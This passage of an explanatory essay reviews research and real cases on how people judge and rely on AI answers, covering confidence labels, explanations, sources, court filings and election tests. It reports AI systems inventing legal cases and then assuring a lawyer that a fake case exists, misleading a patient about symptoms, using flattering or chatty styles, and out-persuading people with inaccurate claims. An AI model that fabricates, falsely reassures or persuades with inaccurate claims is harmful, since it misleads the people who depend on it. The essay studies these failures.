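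In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. In the shortest version, readers saw only a phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Readers' confidence rose with each increase in length, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements of confidence. So the traveller will probably feel surer if her phone gives her three paragraphs on liver enzymes than if it gives her one line, but she will have no better reason to be.

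Readers responded sensibly to words of doubt. They were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "somewhat sure", and most confident after "sure". The researchers kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. In these judgments, readers' confidence had better calibration and resolution. The result is promising, but it is a simulation, because no group of readers saw matched wording throughout.

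The participants' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, and when they rejected the model's choice, their own was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's. This matters less to the traveller, because if she doubts the model's answer she can decide not to take the tablet, without having to work out a better answer herself.

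### Confidence labels that are right and wrong

Expressions of doubt help readers only if they appear on the wrong answers. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026). Participants first solved each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion labeled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles.

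The confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence in a right suggestion or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and showed medium confidence on the other five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels.

Misleading confidence labels made people more likely to reject right suggestions and to accept wrong ones. Fregosi and colleagues looked at people who had started with a wrong answer and then received a right suggestion, and compared how often they kept their answer with how often they switched. Their index, where 1 means that the two were equally common, was 0.54 with helpful labels and 6.29 with misleading ones. So when a right suggestion was labelled as low-confidence, these people mostly ignored it. When a wrong suggestion was labelled as high-confidence,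 people who had started with the right answer were more likely to give it up (0.46 on a similar index, compared with 0.14 with helpful labels).

Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but the labels also have perfect resolution, which no real system can guarantee. The researchers suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated the advice with helpful labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Most of the results have a simpler explanation. If people follow advice labelled high-confidence and disregard advice labelled low-confidence, they will do well when the labels are helpful and badly when they are misleading, even if they can't tell the difference. High or low labels correctly indicated whether to follow the advice on only 8 of 15 puzzles, which is close to chance, yet people still relied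 on them.

### What people learn from confident errors

People can learn to distrust a system's confidence if they see its mistakes. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). A simulated system answered 60 questions and gave a confidence percentage for each answer. The questions had invented premises so that nobody could look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether the system had been right.

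For one group, the system's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right throughout. A second group saw ten answers of this kind, then five wrong ones given with confidence of 70% or more, then 45 more like the first ten. The second group bet 5 cents on average and judged the system correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group. After the five wrong answers, the second group earned about 4.0 cents a question, while the first earned 5.2. A run of right answers given with low confidence also reduced people's earnings, but lowered their bets less.

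A single confident error had no clear effect, but three lowered people's bets by 0.8 cents and five lowered them by 1.4 cents. It was reasonable for people to become wary after five confident errors in a row, but their trust recovered so slowly that they were still wary long after the system's confidence had become a good guide again.

Participants in the game saw the truth after every bet, but the traveller rarely finds out whether an answer about medicines was true. Her trust will therefore depend more on how the answers sound.

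### Sounding friendly and feeling convinced

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, asked 477 people to try a health assistant that gave false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who got a more conversational version trusted it more. The researchers found that the conversational style made people less inclined to think of the assistant as a mere machine, incapable of judgment or feeling.

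Participants also got one of four arrangements for checking: none, a small warning icon, a button they could press, or a button they had to press. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the university's account of the study, reports that nearly half of those with a choice pressed the button. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button. Those who chose to press it may have been more doubtful from the start. Because all the information was false, the experiment can't show whether checking would also lower trust in true information.

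In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave each of 199 people a chatbot that answered three of six questions correctly. Participants could also search the web or ask other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. People still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes to chatbots and little on the answer itself, so some always checked and others never did. People agreed more with wrong answers from a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, than with those from a neutral version.

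Someone who checks every answer has to go through hundreds of sound ones to catch a few bad ones. A person with limited time therefore needs to check the answers most likely to be wrong, but these participants mostly didn't choose what to check on that basis.

Yazan and colleagues also found that consulting another AI system predicted higher accuracy, while ordinary web searching did not. This is weak evidence against searching the web, because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results.

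The best evidence against trusting an answer because it is convincing comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In 18,978 conversations, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's minds about British policy issues or, in one experiment, to raise money for a charity. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared for them.

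People could barely tell when the claims they read were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

The number of claims seemed to matter more than their truth. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. When the researchers made an AI system write at human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. The percentages come from correlations between group averages, and the conversations were about opinions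 rather than drug interactions. But a feeling of conviction that is about as common after false claims as after true ones has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it gives the traveller almost no evidence that her medicines are safe together.

### Explanations and sources

Palod and colleagues came closest to the traveller's position, because they chose people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't check it. They gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Different groups saw the answer alone, the model's reasoning trace (the text a model produces while working towards an answer), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

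| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures support a weaker claim. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and traces widened it as much as two-sided arguments did. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation. Two-sided arguments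 reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by seven points, but with just 25 people in each group and about 100 judgments behind each percentage, a fall of that size could easily be chance.

More worryingly, people judged answers less accurately when they found a reasoning trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached them. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found the trace unhelpful. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful most often, 83% of the time, although a different model had written these afterwards and they contained no information about how the AI had reached its answer.

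*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 308 people. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. The inconsistencies studied were all in explanations for wrong answers (3 of the 12), so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also reject a right answer with an inconsistent explanation.

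The result for sources may be better than people would get in everyday use. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that the researchers had vetted the sources for quality, and that participants opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. Some people may have taken a respectable link as a sign that the answer was right, which works only as long as answers with respectable links tend to be right.

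Warren and colleagues tried to make checking easier by putting the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. They asked 208 people to assess AI fact-checks of claims from professional fact-checking sites. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But people who trusted the system more, and so were more likely to accept its mistakes, tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the evidence.

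### Which remedies help people tell right from wrong

The remedies differ in whether they help people separate right advice from wrong or only move their trust up or down.

| Remedy | Right advice | Wrong advice | Better at telling them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to good sources (Kim and colleagues) | Accepted more | Accepted less | Yes |
| Arguments for and against (Palod and colleagues) | Accepted more | Accepted less | Probably, but from a small sample |
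| Words of doubt that match the model's confidence (Steyvers and colleagues) | Confidence closer to the model's | Confidence closer to the model's | Yes, in a simulation |
| High and low confidence labels (Fregosi and colleagues) | Depends on the label | Depends on the label | Only if the labels are good |
| Button for checking (Liao and Sundar) | Not tested | Trusted less by those who pressed it | Unknown |
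| Money for accuracy (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Not tested | Followed less | Unknown |

The remedies that work best give people information that differs between right and wrong answers. A good source supports a right answer and contradicts a wrong one, and the case against an answer should be stronger when the answer is wrong. A warning icon on every answer can lower trust, but it can't help people tell which answers are wrong. Palod and colleagues cite work by Jessica Bo and others in which several remedies reduced over-reliance on language models without making reliance more appropriate. They also cite a study by Yunfeng Zhang and others in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions.

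The traveller could try two of these remedies tonight. She could ask for the strongest reasons why the medicines might be unsafe together, and for a link to a page that names both, which she would then have to read.

Whether being selective helps also depends on how often the advice is right. In most of these experiments, at least half of the advice was wrong, so that there would be enough errors to study. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and people accept its answers at the rates Palod and colleagues found for two-sided arguments. Out of 100 answers, they would accept 61 of the 90 right ones and reject 5 of the 10 wrong ones. They would therefore judge 66 answers correctly, compared with 90 for someone who accepted everything.

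High stakes can reverse this. For the traveller, relying on a wrong answer costs ten times as much as relying on a right one gains. If she accepted all 100 answers, she would gain 90 and lose 100. People with two-sided arguments would gain 61 and lose 47, and people who saw only the answers would gain 54 and lose 54, which leaves them no better off than if they had believed nothing. (These sums assume that people would accept answers from a more accurate system at the same rates. They would probably accept more of both kinds, especially if they knew its record.)

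## Observations of how people rely on AI claims in real use

In the experiments, people judged answers to questions that a researcher had chosen, and they knew they were being studied. The traveller asks her own question for her own reasons, and nobody is observing her. To learn what people like her do, researchers have to use records such as chat logs, court filings and survey answers.

### How often users question an answer

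*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers together with the message each user sent next. The conversations came from two collections, ShareChat and WildChat. ShareChat holds conversations people had posted publicly, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to let researchers use them. None of the conversations is more recent than October 2025, so many involve models that are now old.

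A language model classified the user's message in each exchange. Users were checking if they asked for a source or wrote "Are you sure?", challenging if they said the answer was wrong or proposed a different one, and accepting if they carried on without doing either. The model excluded messages that did not respond to a checkable claim or recommendation, which left 368,644. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these and accepted it in the rest.

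A human coder reviewed 200 messages that the model had labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the true share could well be higher.

Biswas and Lin estimate that users checked a chatbot's answers about 10% more often, relative to accepting them, when the answers contained words of doubt than when similar answers did not. When the chatbot refused a request, the increase was about 80%, and users also challenged the answer about twice as often. Confident wording made no clear difference to checking. But the wording was not assigned at random, and a chatbot may hedge most on questions where users would have had doubts anyway.

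The features of an answer were poor predictors of what the user would do next, with an AUC of 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. The topic, purpose and stage of the conversation were slightly better predictors, with an AUC of 0.59.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five usable exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. Conversations about technical problems were in this group more often (14%) than conversations about writing (5%). This may be partly because people find out that code is wrong when they run it.

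The answers gave users little to check. About 32% included an appeal to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. A small audit suggested that about a third of these appeals had been wrongly identified, which still leaves roughly 16 answers with an appeal for every one with a web address. Users may have seen some links that the collections did not preserve.

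### What the logs leave out

This study includes only answers that users replied to, so it would miss the traveller if she read that her medicines were safe together and took the tablet without replying. If she rang a pharmacist and then typed "Should I take them with food?", the study would count her as accepting the answer, although she had verified it. Typing "Are you sure?" would count as checking, even though she would only be asking the same system again. The logs don't show which links people opened, what they believed or what they did afterwards.

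Biswas and Lin also did not measure whether the answers were right, so we can't tell whether people questioned too many of them or too few. If a tenth of the answers were wrong, users could have questioned 28.7% of answers overall by questioning every wrong one and about a fifth of the right ones, or by questioning none of the wrong ones and about a third of the right ones.

### Invented cases in court

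In court, each side has a reason to look for mistakes in what the other says. The best-known example is the 2023 case of two New York lawyers, which Judge P. Kevin Castel describes in detail in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

When Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an alleged injury on a flight, Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had never used ChatGPT before and took it to be "like a super search engine". He asked it for cases that would help Mata, and it made some up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document that cited them without reading the cases. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed his research was sound.

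Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Castel couldn't find several of them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They sent excerpts that ChatGPT had written. By then, Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, *Varghese*, and failed to find it. He testified that when he read Avianca's objection, he thought ChatGPT must be getting the case from somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed."

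Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in two legal databases. It isn't clear when he asked. His first statement to the court suggested that ChatGPT had reassured him before he relied on the case. In his second, he said he asked only after the judge threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel treated the shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

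Whenever the lawyer asked whether the case was real, he was asking the system that had invented it. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that there was no such decision. Castel, an experienced judge, also called the fake opinion's legal analysis "gibberish", but a person without legal training might have noticed only a convincing caption and the names of real judges.

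Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill (2026) reports that the database listed 2,184 decisions by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Between those dates, it grew by an average of about five decisions a day.

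Each entry records who used AI, what was false and how the court responded. In one from Pennsylvania, dated 29 May 2026, a lawyer's filing cited one invented case and misrepresented two others. TheNote's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that people representing themselves, rather than lawyers, account for more than 60% of documented American incidents. The figure is provisional because it comes from an unsigned summary of a study, but it is plausible, since these people are the least able to check a legal citation.

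### Why errors come to light where people check

Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, points out that Charlotin's database covers only people who were caught, not everyone who used AI. Its count could rise because more people use AI in court, because they use it more carelessly, or because judges and opponents have become better at catching them. Charlotin has also built a program that checks references automatically. If such tools raised the share of invented cases that people catch from 20% to 40%, the count would double even if the number of mistakes stayed the same.

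We can't calculate an error rate from the count either, because it leaves out filings that relied on AI and contained no false material. The 2,184 cases could come from ten thousand filings that relied on AI or from ten million.

Comparing fields by their known errors is even more misleading. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 false claims in a field where people check half of them, and 5,000 in a field where people can check only 1% of them. People will find 500 errors in the first field and 50 in the second. The second will seem to have a tenth as many errors as the first, although it has five times as many.

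In law, an invented case is easier to expose than a real one cited for the wrong point, so Charlotin's database probably misses more miscited cases than invented ones. The fake *Varghese* decision, for example, cited several real cases for things they don't say.

An AI's medical error may come to light only if someone is harmed. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* (Yarza Navarro-Schär, 2026) describes a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly told him his symptoms were harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor. In July 2025, he went into intensive care with a severe blood clot in his lungs. If his account is right, the hospital's diagnosis exposed the mistake. Someone who got the same advice and recovered might never learn that it was wrong.

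In the traveller's calculation, an unsafe pair of medicines caused a bad reaction only 1 time in 100, so nearly everyone who got wrong advice about such a pair would notice nothing. The few who fell ill might blame the fever. For a bank's secret credit ratings, or an AI system's statements about its own reasons, an error may stay hidden even after it causes harm. When mistakes are this hard to notice, a short list of known ones is almost no evidence that they are rare.

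### Tests of chatbots on voting rules

Testers can avoid this selection effect by choosing the questions themselves and checking all the answers in a sample. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good did this before the November 2026 US elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers entered common Google searches word for word into ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search.

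In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% contained a wrong or outdated fact. Some mistakes were harmless, but 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's contained such a mistake.

Gardner doesn't give rates for the other four platforms, but we can estimate their average. If all seven gave the same number of answers, an average of 13.9% means their rates add up to about 97 percentage points. Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT account for about 68 of those points, so the other four average about 7%. ChatGPT was therefore probably not the most accurate.

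The researchers also asked some questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. For questions about voting, 32% of the Spanish responses were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found in September that 29% of answers to its general English questions were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. ISD classed more than half of these as incomplete or unclear. Of all answers, 12% were inaccurate or outdated, close to the nonprofit's 13.9%. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for the election, and some accurate chatbot answers left out key deadlines. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI had become more accurate but still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers. A voter is unlikely to notice a missing deadline, though they may notice that two answers conflict.

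These tests measured what the chatbots told people but not how people acted on it. A voter who got the wrong deadline may have checked it on an official website or already posted her form.

### What people say about their use and trust

In June 2026, 51% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use AI chatbots. In August 2024, only 33% said they had *ever* used one. Pew also reported that nearly all of those who used chatbots for health information found it helpful. Their reasons for asking included getting a diagnosis and understanding test results or treatments.

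People who find chatbots convenient don't necessarily think their answers are accurate. In an earlier Pew survey, published in April, more than 20% of people said they at least sometimes used chatbots for health information. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly half rated the chatbots very convenient, but only 18% rated them extremely or very accurate.

Fewer people use chatbots for civic matters. In a February survey by Pew Research Center, 13% of adults said they got news from chatbots. The newsletter Anchor Change reports a June poll in which 9% of voters said they had ever used AI to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter. In the same poll, 43% of those who had used AI for political information, or might do so, named checking facts as a purpose. People who use a chatbot to check facts may not check its answers against another source.

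What people say in these surveys may be consistent with what users do in the chat logs. Only 18% called chatbots' health information very accurate, while users in the logs accepted about 71% of answers without visible question. But these were different people asking about different things, and many of the logged conversations were about writing or code. Even the same person could consistently do both. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right 75% of the time might not call it "very accurate" but still sensibly follow its advice on what to cook, because she loses little if dinner goes wrong.

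Neither figure shows whether people's trust is calibrated, because for that we need to know how often the answers they trusted were right. Suppose that voters using each platform are 85% confident in what it tells them about voting. We can compare this with the October test:

| Platform | Answers without a wrong or outdated fact | Confidence of 85% would be |
|---|---|---|
| All seven together | 86% | about right |
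| ChatGPT | about 90% | slightly too low |
| Copilot | about 75% | 10 points too high |
| Claude | about 67% | 18 points too high |

A survey would find the same trust in every row, and chat logs might show the same behaviour. We need the accuracy figures to see that some of these voters are overconfident, and those figures apply only if the voters ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did. A voter who relies on Claude only for the date of the election may be right to be 85% sure, even if Claude often gets the registration rules wrong.

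The experiments on films could show overconfidence because the researchers recorded both people's confidence and the right answers. To do the same for real use, researchers could ask volunteers how sure they are each time a chatbot answers a question about medicines, and then have pharmacists check the answers. Knowing they were in a study might make the volunteers more careful than usual. But researchers would learn even less from a survey that asked the traveller a month later whether the answer was helpful. If she took the tablet and her fever went down, she would probably say yes, whether or not the medicines were safe together.
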